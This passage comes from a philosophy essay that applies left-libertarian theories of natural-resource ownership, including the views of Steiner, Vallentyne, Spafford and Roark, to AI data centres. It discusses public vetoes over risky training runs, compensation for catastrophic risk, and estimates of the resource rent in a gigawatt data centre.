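Majority rule removes the hold-outs, but it also takes away the protection that made Infirm equal to Able. In a version of Cohen's story with two infirm people, Able still makes 10 and each of the three needs 2. If all three must agree, they split the surplus of 4 equally and each gets about 3.3 in total. If two votes out of three are enough, Able needs only one of the infirm. Whoever he leaves out will starve, so the two may undercut each other until one accepts 2 for his vote. Able then keeps 8 and the other infirm person gets nothing.

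A developer who needed a majority could do something similar by promising a dividend to 51% of the public and leaving the rest with the noise, the water shortage or a larger share of the danger. An individual who thought the project reckless would have a vote but no right to refuse. Her position would be stronger than under a pure payment claim, since she could try to persuade the others, but much weaker than that of an ordinary landowner, who can turn down an offer whatever her neighbours think. The result would also depend on who counts as a voter, which is a separate problem about who may act for the owners.

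### A threshold of scale or danger

The obvious compromise is to require consent only for projects above some threshold. People could build houses and clinics without asking, but a very large or very dangerous AI project would need the public's approval. This would answer most of Vallentyne's objections, because people would remain free to act in ordinary ways, their possessions would be secure, and seeking approval would take little effort compared with the project itself.

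A threshold of scale has some basis in the ownership of nature. One of Vallentyne's reasons for dispensing with consent is that a person who takes no more than her fair share does not need it. That reason no longer applies once she takes more, so the fair share would be a natural place for the threshold. But this threshold is hard to apply to a company. Suppose a country's natural resources yield a rent of 10 per person, and a data centre stands on a site with a rent of 400,000. That is far more than one share, but a company with 40,000 shareholders could argue that each has contributed his own share and that the company has therefore not crossed the threshold.

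Scale is also a poor measure of danger. A threshold based on land or energy use would cover a large hospital, a steelworks and a wheat farm, but not a small laboratory breeding a dangerous virus or an AI developer who had found a way to do something equally dangerous with very little computing power. As developers became more efficient, they could do more without asking permission.

A threshold of danger would pick out the right projects, but it is doubtful that ownership would then explain why they need consent, because the amount of natural resources a developer used would make no difference. A dangerous training run would be just as dangerous if the developer used only his fair share, and anyone who wanted a threshold of danger would presumably still want the public to be able to refuse. If he used far more than his share to grow tomatoes, he could go ahead without consent.

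Ownership might still affect what happens above the threshold. A woman who owns a barn may refuse to rent it to a firework maker without proving that it is likely to burn down, or giving any reason at all. Her neighbours, who own only their houses and bodies, would have to show that the risk to them was great enough to wrong them. If the public were in the barn owner's position, it could refuse a training run on suspicion alone. This would be an advantage where experts disagree about how dangerous a system is and nobody can prove much either way.

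But the public is in that position only if it already owns the relevant right. Joint owners who started with a veto over everything could consent in advance to all ordinary uses and keep their veto for dangerous ones. The threshold would then be their policy, and their ownership would entitle them to adopt it. It would equally entitle them to set the threshold low enough to stop hospitals and houses. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to say that the veto never covered hospitals and houses, and the most natural reason is that they do not endanger anybody. The public's right would then be based on danger. So the threshold provides most of the justification that ownership was meant to provide, and a defender of it would do better to argue directly from the risk.

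### Spafford and the power to exclude

Another way to deny developers control over their sites may be to deny that they could ever have acquired them. In *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, Spafford uses a much stricter version of the Lockean proviso than Nozick's to argue that no one owns natural resources.

On this version, an appropriation succeeds only if nobody would be worse off than if the appropriator had never existed, supposing that everyone respected the new owner's claims. Spafford gives the example of a fishpond that people would soon empty if nobody owned it. An owner who limits the fishing may make nearly everyone better off. But someone who wants fish only for the next few weeks would be worse off, and her loss alone makes the appropriation fail. The appropriation also fails if the owner would otherwise have paid somebody to stay away, because that person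 loses the payment. A developer who would be willing to pay the neighbours to keep off a site therefore cannot acquire it by fencing it.

Spafford adds a second condition, which is that the owner must not be able to leave anyone worse off by waiving some of his claims and enforcing the rest. Suppose an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker would like to swim every morning. Her sunscreen would spoil the only drinking water, so she is better off overall if the explorer always keeps her out. But he could let her swim once, which would spoil the water, and then forbid all later swims, leaving her worse off than if he had never claimed the waterfall. Since he would have the power to do this, his claim fails from the start. Almost any owner could use his rights selectively in this way, so Spafford concludes that practically nobody has ever acquired a natural resource.

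Nozick's followers would object that the right comparison is between the whole system of private property and a world without it. Spafford replies with the case of a nurse who slips a small metal ball into a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but this does not justify inserting the ball. This is a good reply, and it applies to AI companies too. Whatever the benefits of private property in general, people made worse off by a particular data centre may still have a complaint about it.

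The second condition is less convincing. Ownership is a bundle of rights, so if the problem is that an owner might waive his claims selectively, he could be denied that power and keep the rest. Spafford does much the same for self-ownership. He finds that full rights over one's body would breach the proviso, so he narrows those rights until they satisfy it rather than concluding that nobody owns herself. A developer could ask him to narrow rights over land in the same way. The result would probably be much weaker than ordinary property, since the short-term fish eater's objection would still apply, but it might include some power to keep people out.

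If Spafford is right, a developer has no such power. Other people would have no duty to stay off the site just because a company had fenced or bought it, since the seller did not own it either. The machines are made from ore and sand that nobody rightly acquired, so the company's title to them would presumably fail too. The ring of guards would not help the company either. In one of Spafford's cases, a person blocks the only doorway to someone's office, which will make her late and cost her part of her wages. Spafford's narrower version of self-ownership lets her push the person aside, because her gain does not come from contact with that person's body. For the same reason, someone who stood to gain from getting into a data centre could push past a guard.

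She could not necessarily do as she liked once inside. Spafford holds that luck egalitarianism governs how people may use unowned things, so she might wrong others by switching off machines they relied on, if this left them unfairly worse off. The same principle would govern the developer's use of the machines. Although he would have lost the right to keep her out, she would still have no right to make him stop, which is the right a public worried about a training run needs.

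Spafford has a separate argument against property, based on consent. Landowners have authority over other people, since they can give them a duty to keep off by telling them to. Spafford thinks that such authority requires the consent of the people subject to it, and nobody ever consented to the appropriation of natural resources. This resembles Grunebaum's version of joint ownership, except that each person can withhold her consent only for herself. If she does, the developer's fence does not bind her, but he may go on working behind it. By the same principle, Spafford thinks that people have to obey the law only if they have consented to do so, and that almost nobody has. A developer who had never consented would have no duty to obey a law against dangerous training runs merely because it was the law.

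## Catastrophic risk and the duty to leave enough for others

Competitive rent is a poor measure of danger, and a public that vetoes dangerous projects objects mainly to the danger and only incidentally to the use of its property. Left-libertarians can also object under the Lockean proviso, which requires leaving enough for others. A developer whose AI system ruined the world's land and water would violate it and could hardly pay people for the loss. If people can see in advance that he could not pay, they may be entitled to stop him.

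### The proviso on use

Most left-libertarians applied the proviso only to people who claim resources as their property. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) say that they had both made this mistake. If the proviso covered only claims of ownership, someone in a crowded world could destroy natural resources on a massive scale without injustice, as long as he never claimed to own them. In an exchange in the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), Vallentyne wrote that if nature were unowned in the fullest sense, anyone would be free to poison all the world's water, which he finds implausible when it harms others.

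Vallentyne follows Eric Roark, whose dissertation, *Using and Coming to Own* (2008), argues that people who use common resources without appropriating them owe the competitive value of those resources, just as appropriators do. Avery Kolers explains the reasoning in a review of Roark's later book, *Removing the Commons*. Someone who appropriates a spring takes away other people's moral liberty to drink from it, while someone who walls it off without claiming it leaves them that liberty but makes it useless. Excessive appropriation is objectionable because it leaves others too little to use, and excessive use is objectionable for the same reason.

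Steiner and Vallentyne also draw on a case from the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack. People form a ring around a man without touching him. He cannot leave without pushing one of them, which would normally violate that person's self-ownership. If they are entitled to stand there, he has to stay. Mack avoids this conclusion by denying that they may use the ground this way, and Steiner and Vallentyne agree that use needs some limit. The same reasoning weakens the position of a developer who rings his machines with guards. If his use of the site breaches the proviso, the guards may lose some of their protection against people who come to stop him.

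In Steiner and Vallentyne's version, a person may use or appropriate an unowned resource if and only if everyone this adversely affects is left with at least an equally valuable initial opportunity to use natural resources. She can make up for using too much of one thing by leaving more of another, so someone who has used more than her share of oil may leave extra water or a factory that others can use. The proviso on use is therefore still mainly a rule about compensation. But because of the "only if", a person who cannot make up the difference was never at liberty to use the resource.

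Roark and Vallentyne both treat the proviso as a continuing condition, so a developer who satisfied it last year may breach it now. The public's claim could therefore grow if his work began to do more damage. A continuing proviso can also work against people who want to leave a resource alone. Kolers imagines a farming village that unexpectedly finds oil beneath it. The villagers would rather leave it there, but outsiders would bid a great deal for it, so the villagers must pay or leave. A village that refused to make way for a data centre could be in the same position.

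### A 1% chance of losing everything

Suppose that the natural resources everyone shares are worth 100, that a training run has a 1% chance of destroying them all, and that the developer has other assets of 5. The expected loss is 1. If the disaster happens, the developer is liable for 100, but the others can collect at most 5, and nothing if nobody survives.

Liability after the event would do little to discourage him. He can lose no more than 5, so his expected payment is only 0.05. If he cared only about money, he would go ahead for a profit of 0.1, even though the expected loss is ten times that profit.

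He could instead pay the expected loss of 1 in advance, which he can afford. He would then give up any run worth less than 1 to him. Advance payment would also fit Roark's view that users should start paying as soon as they start using a resource. But it is odd as compensation, because in 99 cases out of 100 the others receive 1 for a loss that never happens, and in the remaining case they receive 1 and lose 100. A motor insurer deals with this by collecting from many drivers and paying the few who crash, but here there is no second stock of natural resources to pay from. Money cannot buy clean water if none is left, and it cannot compensate anyone if nobody survives.

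Another possibility is to require the developer to post a bond, which he would forfeit if the disaster happened. If the run endangered only one region, he might find an insurer elsewhere willing to post a bond of 100 for him. If he could not, he would have to abandon the run. If the run endangered the whole world, no insurer could provide a reliable bond, because the disaster would destroy the insurer's own assets, so requiring full security would amount to a ban.

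A ban therefore follows if the proviso requires developers to guarantee payment for everything they might destroy. Whether it requires this depends on whether it counts risks or results. Suppose ten people, including the developer, own a stock worth 100, so each has an equal share of 10. If the proviso counts results, a developer who destroys the whole stock has used 100 and owes the other nine 90. He cannot plead that shares are still equal because everyone now has nothing. Steiner and Vallentyne reject this defence using a case in which two people share resources worth 60 and one of them uses up 20 of his 30. He may not then claim half of the remaining 40, because each person has a right to an equal initial share and he has already used most of his.

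If the proviso counts risks instead, the developer has used only 1 of his share of 10 and owes nobody anything. Some of what Steiner and Vallentyne write suggests this reading. They say that the value of an initial opportunity depends on the chances of later good and bad luck, but not on how the luck turns out. They also assume throughout that everyone knows how each act will affect people's interests, so they never have to decide a case like this one.

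Counting only risks leads to a bad result. Each of the ten owners could take a 10% risk of destroying everything and stay within their share of 10. If all of them did so independently, the chance of losing everything would be about 65%, yet nobody would have taken too much. Kolers finds a related problem in Roark's account. One person who consumes more than an equal share of the environment may not alone deprive anyone of anything, because the harm begins only when many people do the same.

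Among eight billion owners, a single developer would exceed his share almost at once, since 1% of everything is the combined share of 80 million people. But a company with several hundred million customers might ask 80 million of them to contribute their shares, which would cover the risk if those customers gave up all other use of nature. It is hard to believe that 80 million people could make it permissible to gamble with what belongs to everyone else. This is a good reason to count results, at least when nobody could pay for the damage.

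### Stopping the developer beforehand

Even if the developer would owe the others 90 after a disaster, it does not follow that they may stop him beforehand. Vallentyne lists prior restraint among the enforcement rights that come with ownership, but he considers the content of those rights indeterminate, so a left-libertarian has to argue separately for any particular version of them.

Vallentyne offers part of such an argument in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* (2011). In his view, a person may use force against someone who would otherwise infringe her rights if three conditions hold. The force must reduce the uncompensated harm she can expect to suffer. She must have no gentler option that would work as well for her without infringing anyone else's rights. And the harm she does must be proportionate to the harm she prevents.

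Vallentyne accepts that even a 1% chance of harm ten years from now could justify some force, because he sees no difference in principle between a danger two minutes away and an equally likely danger two years away. He applies the same reasoning to failures to pay compensation as well as to physical attacks, and he sees no fundamental difference between damage to property and injury to a person. A developer who might destroy other people's shares and fail to pay for them could therefore be restrained beforehand.

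This restraint has fairly exact limits. Suppose the nine other owners could collect nothing after a disaster, so that each has an expected loss of 0.1, or 0.9 in total. Suppose also that their losses can be added together, that these sums measure well-being, and that the owners can only allow the run or stop it completely. If the developer could not have known of the danger, they may stop the run only if he would lose no more than 0.9, because Vallentyne gives harm to an innocent person the same weight as harm to his victims. If the developer is responsible for the risk but could not have known that the run was wrong, the limit rises by the amount of the risk, to 1.8. In either case, they may not stop a run that is worth 3 to him.

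Vallentyne would set far looser limits for someone who could have known that he was acting wrongly, but he leaves those limits to another paper. The looser limits might well apply to a developer who knowingly risked a debt he could never pay, and the others could then stop him even if he would lose a great deal.

This right is much weaker than a veto, which would let the others stop the developer even if he offered to compensate them or make the site secure. Since only uncompensated harm counts, he could probably end their right to stop him by paying each of them 0.1 in advance. If better security at the site would remove the danger as effectively as stopping him would, at no cost to them, they would have to let him install it and carry on.

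The right also depends on real danger. Vallentyne holds that whether force is permissible depends on objective probabilities, and he adds that if the world is deterministic, every such probability is zero or one. If a run would in fact do no harm, people who stop it infringe the developer's rights, even if the best evidence suggests that it is dangerous. A barn owner who turns away a firework maker doesn't have this problem, since she needs no reason. Vallentyne says that because knowledge is so limited, it may be best in practice to use force only against harm that is under way, imminent or very likely. Experts may disagree about whether harm from an AI system fits any of these descriptions.

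### What self-ownership already forbids

These sums include only the loss of natural resources. A disaster that destroyed the world's land and water would also kill people, and those people have a separate complaint because they own their bodies.

How much risk to their bodies they can object to depends on how strictly one reads self-ownership. Vallentyne and colleagues give the example of a woman who is putting out a dangerous fire and accidentally sends a chip of stone flying a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks a man's hand. In the strict sense of full self-ownership, she has violated his rights. Most people with libertarian sympathies would disagree, so Vallentyne and colleagues also define a looser sense. It agrees with the strict sense except perhaps where at least one of four conditions holds:

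- There was only a very small probability that the act would affect the other person's body.
- Any harm would be trivial.
- Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.
- The act brings enormous benefits to others, for example by avoiding a social catastrophe.

David Sobel points out in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* that very mild pollution and aeroplanes flying overhead impose small risks on people who have not agreed to them. If everyone has a powerful right against all such risks, nobody has much freedom to act. Sobel examines the most sophisticated attempts to solve this problem while keeping libertarian self-ownership, and finds serious flaws in all of them.

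Many philosophers defend a right against risk on other grounds, but they too run into notorious puzzles when they try to spell it out, as Martin Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. He thinks they have focused too much on the nature of rights, and he looks for a solution in the nature of risk.

Under the strict reading, a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone would clearly wrong people, because each of them has a right to refuse the risk. The public wanted this kind of consent right from joint ownership. Under the looser reading, the verdict is uncertain. Death is not a trivial harm, and a developer who has heard the warnings cannot call it unforeseeable. But he could argue that 1% is a very small probability, or that his system will bring enormous benefits by curing diseases, and if he is right about either, the looser reading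 does not settle whether the run violates anyone's rights.

Excusing him so easily would be a mistake. A 1% chance of flicking a hand and a 1% chance of killing eight billion people are equally small probabilities, but the second amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A sensible version of the looser reading would judge the probability and the harm together, so that a small chance excused only a modest harm. Vallentyne and colleagues' example of an enormous benefit is avoiding a catastrophe, which is also a weak basis for excusing an act that might cause one. Their definition permits these refinements because it leaves the hard cases open instead of deciding them in the risk-taker's favor.

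As Kolers describes Roark's view, people can't make use of owning themselves without access to themselves, and a living body needs air, water and food. Someone who makes the air too poisonous to breathe attacks other people's self-ownership, just as a nurse who smothers a patient attacks the patient's. If Roark is right, destroying the natural resources people need to survive would violate self-ownership even before we consider fair shares.

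Shared ownership also protects people against losses they would survive. For example, an accident might ruin most of the world's farmland but leave everyone enough to eat, or an AI system might end up controlling most of the world's mines and power stations without injuring anybody. Everyone would still own their own body, but they would have a complaint about their share of the land and ore, because Vallentyne's proviso forbids monopolising natural resources as well as destroying them.

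In a disaster that kills everyone, a person's claim to natural resources adds almost nothing to her claim over her own body. Someone about to die has little reason to complain about her share of the world's copper. Her claim over her body is also harder to override by paying compensation. Vallentyne thinks that a gentle push can be fully compensated, and that full compensation removes the justification for using force against the person who pushes. But no payment could compensate her for being killed, so a developer's wealth would not remove her right to stop a lethal run.

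### Future people

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. They don't yet have bodies for self-ownership to protect, so shared ownership may seem to offer them something that self-ownership does not.

Steiner and Vallentyne are unsure whether future people have rights. Under Steiner's choice theory, only beings who can make choices have rights. People not yet born cannot choose, so it seems that nobody now owes them anything as a matter of justice. Steiner and Vallentyne admit that this is awkward, because someone who sets a time bomb today that will certainly kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow seems to wrong her. Under Vallentyne's theory, rights protect choices first but also interests. Future people will have interests, so his theory avoids the problem. He and Steiner assume for the rest of their discussion that future people have rights.

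Steiner and Vallentyne divide natural resources among individuals rather than generations. Suppose ten people live first and twenty live after them. The philosopher Axel Gosseries was inclined to divide the resources equally between the two generations, so the first ten people could use up half. Steiner and Vallentyne give each of the thirty people an equal share, so the first ten may use up only a third. If the two generations overlap and the resources are worth 90, each of the first ten may hold 9 until the others arrive, and after that owes compensation for anything above 3. The longer humanity can expect to last, the more people must share the resources, so a developer's share is smaller and he exceeds it more easily by destroying something.

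A developer might object that his share should not shrink when other people choose to have children. Steiner and Vallentyne partly agree. Their calculation applies to people who would come into existence whatever anyone did. When parents deliberately have a child, the duty to give the child a fair share falls first on them, and on everyone else only if the parents cannot do so. This would protect the developer from much of the effect of population growth. It would protect him less after a disaster, because parents who had lost their resources could not provide the share, and the duty would fall on others, including him.

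Vallentyne holds that people who are certain to exist in the future have the same rights as people alive now. He treats the claims of people who merely might exist as a much more complex problem, which he does not try to solve. He and Steiner do maintain that nobody has a duty of justice to bring a possible person into existence, however wonderful her life would be. If she never exists, she never acquires rights that someone could violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* likewise argues that future people can have rights against the present generation without having a right to exist.

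These distinctions have a strange implication for extinction. As far as future people's shares are concerned, the developer has more to answer for if humanity survives a disaster than if it doesn't. If a disaster ruins half of the world's natural resources and ten billion people are born afterwards, each of them may complain about having too little. If it kills everyone at once, nobody is born afterwards to complain.

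If a training run has a 1% chance of causing extinction, nobody who would be born later is certain to exist. The risk makes the people of the next century merely possible people instead of definite future people. Much smaller events also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Erasmus programme for university exchanges in Europe. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may have been born as a result, most of whom would probably not have existed if their parents had stayed at home.

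The encyclopedia answers a similar worry by arguing that we can owe something to future people without knowing who they will be, because everyone has a right to subsistence simply as a human being. This is convincing if people will have to live on a ruined planet, whoever they are, but it does not help with extinction, which would leave nobody to whom the developer could owe subsistence.

Someone who believes that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive could say that losing the world's future is bad whether or not it wrongs any particular person. Philosophers call this an impersonal view, and according to the encyclopedia, many theorists think a plausible ethics of future generations needs one. But left-libertarian justice is only about what people owe one another. Steiner and Vallentyne allow that an act may be just and still be wrong for impersonal reasons,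 but Vallentyne does not believe in impersonal duties. For him, the complaint about extinction has to come from the people it kills, including any born between the training run and the disaster.

### Whether the benefits could pay for the risk

A developer could also accept the proviso and reply that his work will leave others more than enough. Steiner and Vallentyne make a similar point about the present generation. They assume that it is using far more than its share of natural resources, but speculate that future people will have opportunities at least as good as today's because they will inherit knowledge and technology. They stress that they do not know enough facts to be sure.

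Suppose the training run has a 1% chance of destroying the stock of 100 and a 99% chance of adding 10 to it. The expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss is 1, so the stock is worth 8.9 more on average. With ten owners, each expected share rises from 10 to 10.89, so nobody has a complaint if the proviso applies to expected shares.

The size of the benefit depends on who receives it, because Steiner and Vallentyne count what people add to the world for all to use. A medical discovery that anyone may copy would count in full, but a developer who charges heavily for a patented medicine has kept much of its value. If only 0.5 of the 10 reached the common stock, the expected gain would be 0.495, less than the expected loss of 1.

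People also receive the benefit only if they have lost nothing. If the run succeeds, they receive 10. If it fails, they lose 100 and receive nothing. The developer has offered them a favourable bet, but no compensation if they lose it.

Suppose a man takes 100 from his neighbour's savings without asking and places a bet with a 99% chance of returning 110. Even if he wins and gives her all of it, he has wronged her, because the money was hers and she was entitled to refuse. Under the views of Vallentyne and Roark, however, she is entitled only to a fair share of the value of natural resources, and a generous enough bet may provide that, at least in expectation. Her life, by contrast, is fully her own, so under the strict reading of self-ownership, good odds don't excuse risking it. Under the looser reading, the developer could again appeal to enormous benefits.

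Roark has a further reason to welcome such benefits. In a case that Kolers quotes, each person's equal share of nature is very small, but a "super-genius" could make everyone ten times better off if she could use most of it. A proviso that forced her to leave as much of the same resources for others would prevent this, so Roark lets her compensate them in some other form. Kolers replies that if she would do this work only on the condition that she also keep the competitive value of the resources, the same reasoning would allow her to keep it, because everyone else would still be better off. Left-libertarianism would then be no different from the right-libertarian view it was meant to replace.

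Roark could answer that compensating people in another form is different from compensating them less, and that the proviso requires equal value, not just an improvement. This is a good answer, but it commits him to refusing some arrangements that would make everyone richer, which is what he disliked about the stricter proviso. A left-libertarian who accepted a developer's promised benefits merely because they outweighed the risk would face a more serious objection. The developer would owe others no particular share, and could satisfy them with whatever benefits his project happened to produce.

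Suppose that a training run will either cause immediate extinction or leave the world richer. Later generations would have the least to object to, because anyone born after the run will live in the richer world, and some of them would not have existed if the developer had held back. None of them, however many there are, could complain that the developer left too little. The objection has to come from people alive at the time of the run, who could lose their lives as well as their shares of natural resources.

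## How much of a data centre is natural resource

Most of what a data centre developer buys is man-made, including processors, cooling pipes, transformers and electricity. The prices of these goods include some resource rent, but most of the cost is labour and equipment. Under the equal-share view, only the rent counts towards what the developer owes the public.

### Tracing the inputs back to nature

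The site is the simplest input. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas occupies 875 acres and will cost $32 billion to build and equip. The US Department of Agriculture's *Land Values 2026 Summary* gives an average price of $6,020 an acre for cropland and $2,000 for pasture. At the cropland price, the whole site would cost about $5.3 million, which is less than 0.02% of the total. Even this slightly overstates the natural part, because the price of cropland includes the value of the work done to clear it.

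Developers pay far more for land where they can get electricity. Pascus's *Rise of the Data Center 'Wildcatters'* (2026) describes entrepreneurs who buy land in the hope of securing a power supply for it, much as oil prospectors bought land in the hope of striking oil. One firm, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, sold a 1,900-acre site with 1.3 gigawatts of secured power for $200 million, or about $105,000 an acre, which is 17 times the average for cropland. The buyer plans to build a $15 billion complex there for Oracle and OpenAI. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) finds that the prices of sites with and without power are diverging sharply, and CoStar News' *Prices for land with power access jump 51%* (2026) reports how fast prices for sites with power are rising in key markets.

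It is hard to say how much of that $200 million is resource rent. Part of the price pays for Cloverleaf's work in negotiating with utilities and buying electrical equipment. Another part pays for being near transmission lines, which people built. But an empty field near a transmission line is still a natural resource, and its competitive value is higher if rival bidders would pay more for it. Steiner's view would therefore count the location's value as resource rent, even though other people's building work created that value. Kirzner would presumably credit it to the entrepreneur who spotted the location.

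Electricity usually starts with a fuel. Stargate Abilene will at first burn natural gas on site, and later draw more on the grid and on Texas wind. Gas at Henry Hub, the main American pricing point, cost $3.04 per million British thermal units (BTU) in March 2026, according to the energy training company EUCI. Most of that price covers finding, drilling for and processing the gas. The rent is what the owner of the gas could charge for letting somebody take it out of the ground. Drillers often pay this as a royalty, a share of their sales.

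Nobody pays for sunlight or wind directly, so landowners collect the rent from them through what they charge for sunny or windy sites. Solar panels supplying an average of one gigawatt would cover 28,000 acres if they produced a quarter of their maximum output over the year and each megawatt of panels took up 7 acres. At the average price of pasture, that land would cost $56 million, or $5.6 million a year if the owner wants a 10% return. Even a modest royalty on enough gas to produce the same electricity would cost several times as much. A developer who switched from gas to solar power would therefore occupy much more land but owe less for the natural resources used.

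Chips start as quartz, which refiners turn into pure silicon. Other firms slice the silicon into wafers, and a factory called a foundry makes processors from them. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which reports an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, puts the foundry's revenue at 2.5–3% of the capital cost of a data centre that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. The foundry buys its wafers out of that revenue, so the quartz in the processors must be worth far less than $1.1 billion per gigawatt. The copper in cables, transformers and cooling systems probably contributes more rent than the quartz.

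### The arithmetic for one gigawatt

Take a data centre that draws one gigawatt in total and runs flat out all year. Over 8,760 hours, it uses 8.76 terawatt-hours.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at around $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. The cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of power that reaches the servers, of which computing hardware accounts for $30 billion. If the same proportions hold, a $30 billion data centre contains about $20.5 billion of hardware and $9.5 billion of everything else.

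These sums need converting to yearly costs to be comparable with a fuel bill. A cost model from Epoch AI uses a yearly charge of 24% for hardware and 13% for buildings, which covers wear and investors' expected return. That comes to $4.9 billion for the hardware and $1.2 billion for the rest. At the model's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 8.76 terawatt-hours cost $730 million. The total is about $6.9 billion a year, excluding staff, maintenance and taxes, so it slightly overstates rent's share.

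The amounts of rent depend on several assumptions:

- Site: Cloverleaf's price works out at $154 million per gigawatt. If all of it is rent and the owner wants a 10% return, the rent is $15 million a year.
- Fuel: Assume that all the electricity comes from gas, and that the plant burns 7 million BTU per megawatt-hour. At $3.04 per million BTU, the gas costs $186 million. If a fifth of that is rent, the rent is $37 million.
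- Minerals: Assume that the data centre contains 30,000 tonnes of copper at $12,000 a tonne, worth $360 million, and that steel, aluminium and other metals bring the total to $600 million. If a fifth is rent, that makes $120 million. Assume also that the foundry and the memory makers together receive $2.2 billion, and that 1% of this is rent on quartz and other minerals, which adds $22 million. At the yearly charges of 13% and 24%, the two amounts come to $21 million a year.
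- Suppliers: The factories that make the equipment also occupy land and burn fuel. If this accounts for 1% of the yearly cost of hardware and buildings, it adds $62 million.

The high estimate counts as rent half of the price of gas and metals, 5% of what the foundry and memory makers receive, and 3% of the yearly cost of hardware and buildings. Its figure for the site comes from CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, which reports that buying the site accounts for 7% of the cost of a new data centre, excluding AI chips.

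| Rent per year | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Site | $15 million | $67 million |
| Fuel | $37 million | $93 million |
| Minerals | $21 million | $65 million |
| Suppliers' land and fuel | $62 million | $185 million |
| Total | $135 million | $410 million |
| Share of yearly cost | 2% | 6% |

The suppliers' figure, nearly half of the total, is the least reliable because it is little more than a guess. The general result is more reliable, since the main estimate would rise only to about 4% even if the site cost ten times as much. More expensive electricity would not necessarily raise the share. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average industrial price of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for August 2026, which would put the bill at $844 million. But if the increase pays for new power lines, it is a cost of equipment and adds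 hardly any rent.

The lifespan of the chips matters more. In Epoch AI's model, a somewhat larger data centre, with a gigawatt for its computing equipment alone, costs $8.5 billion a year. That rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Developers who replace their chips sooner therefore spend a smaller share of their money on the site and its fuel.

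### What the whole industry uses

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, enough to run about 55 one-gigawatt data centres at full power all year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing alone draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

Suppose the figure is 30 gigawatts. The sites would cover about 22,000 acres at Stargate Abilene's ratio of land to power, or about 44,000 acres (69 square miles) at Cloverleaf's. At 30,000 tonnes per gigawatt, they would contain 900,000 tonnes of copper. Epoch AI estimates that American data centres of all kinds directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, while American agriculture used about 2,000 times as much.

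On the main estimate, the rent on 30 gigawatts would be about $4 billion a year, or 50 cents for each of the world's eight billion people. The high estimate gives about $1.50 each. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, but most of that money buys things to which, on Steiner's view, the public has no direct claim.

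Under Steiner's scheme, people would also receive a share of the rent from farmland, oil fields and city centres, which would probably be far larger than the rent from the resources AI uses. Treating AI as a resource industry therefore wouldn't raise much money. A government that wanted a large share of AI profits would do better to tax them, but it would need a justification other than the public's claim to natural resources.

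### Cheap but necessary inputs

The gas in the example contains only $37 million of rent a year, but without gas or another source of power, $30 billion of buildings and machines would stand idle.

Competitive prices measure what a little more of something is worth to rival users, and they can be low even when everyone needs some of it. They suit the equal-share view, under which the developer pays only for what other people give up.

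If the public has a right to consent, natural resources' share of the cost makes no difference. The public can stop a developer whose machines cannot run without its gas by refusing to supply it. Suppose the project would earn him $1 billion a year above all his costs. The payment claim is fixed at $135 million on the main estimate, but a public with a veto could also demand much of the $1 billion, or refuse any price.

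Ordinary ownership can let the owners of 2% of a thing's value control the other 98%, even when that comes mostly from other people's labour and equipment. For example, a woman who owns one acre in the middle of a planned site can refuse to sell, however little the acre is worth compared with the data centre. Someone may object that such control is disproportionate. Governments use compulsory purchase partly to overcome such refusals, so the objection supports limiting her veto, but it does not show that small owners cannot have one.

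A more practical difficulty is that the developer needs some land and power, but not hers in particular. Epoch AI says that the distance between a data centre and its users matters surprisingly little, because AI models take much longer to process a request than a signal takes to travel. Even if a data centre were on the Moon, the processing might take longer than the transmission. A landowner who refuses to sell may therefore only send the developer to another state. (He would not escape left-libertarianism by going to the Moon, which is a natural resource too.)

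Power restricts a developer more. Epoch AI calculates that the 30 gigawatts AI data centres in the United States may need by late 2027 equal about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Most countries could host a few very large data centres, but only a handful could supply the whole industry. A refusal by the public in one of those countries would therefore have much more effect than a refusal by one landowner, and a refusal on behalf of all humanity would leave the developer nowhere to build.

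### Who owes for the ore in a purchased chip

The developer might say that he took hardly anything from nature himself. He bought finished chips at the market price from a company that bought wafers from another company, and a miner at the start of the chain dug up the quartz. If anyone failed to pay the public, he could argue, it was the miner or the landowner.

The public can reply with Steiner's view that titles to artefacts depend on titles to nature. The title to a made thing can be no more valid than the title to each of its "ancestors". Steiner treats labour similarly. Since slaves own their labour, their masters have no title to what the slaves make. A trained AI model is also a made thing, and its ancestors include the gas that the developer burned to train it.

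Suppose the miner took more than his share and never paid what he owed. A defect in the miner's title might affect the developer in at least three ways:

- The chip might be like a stolen bicycle. The thief had no title to sell, so an honest buyer gets none.
- The chip might be like bread from a baker who hasn't paid for his flour. The baker owes the miller money, but the customer owns the bread.
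- The chip might be like a house with an unpaid mortgage. The buyer owns the house, but the lender can recover the debt from it.

A stolen bicycle is a poor comparison on most left-libertarian views, because its owner can ask for it back, whereas the ore was unowned when the miner took it. If the miner's title was void, the ore remained unowned, so other people could use it but could not order the developer to stop. Steiner also describes the wrong as an *unredressed* acquisition or retention of more than an equal portion, which suggests that payment can put it right, so the defect in the title looks more like a debt.

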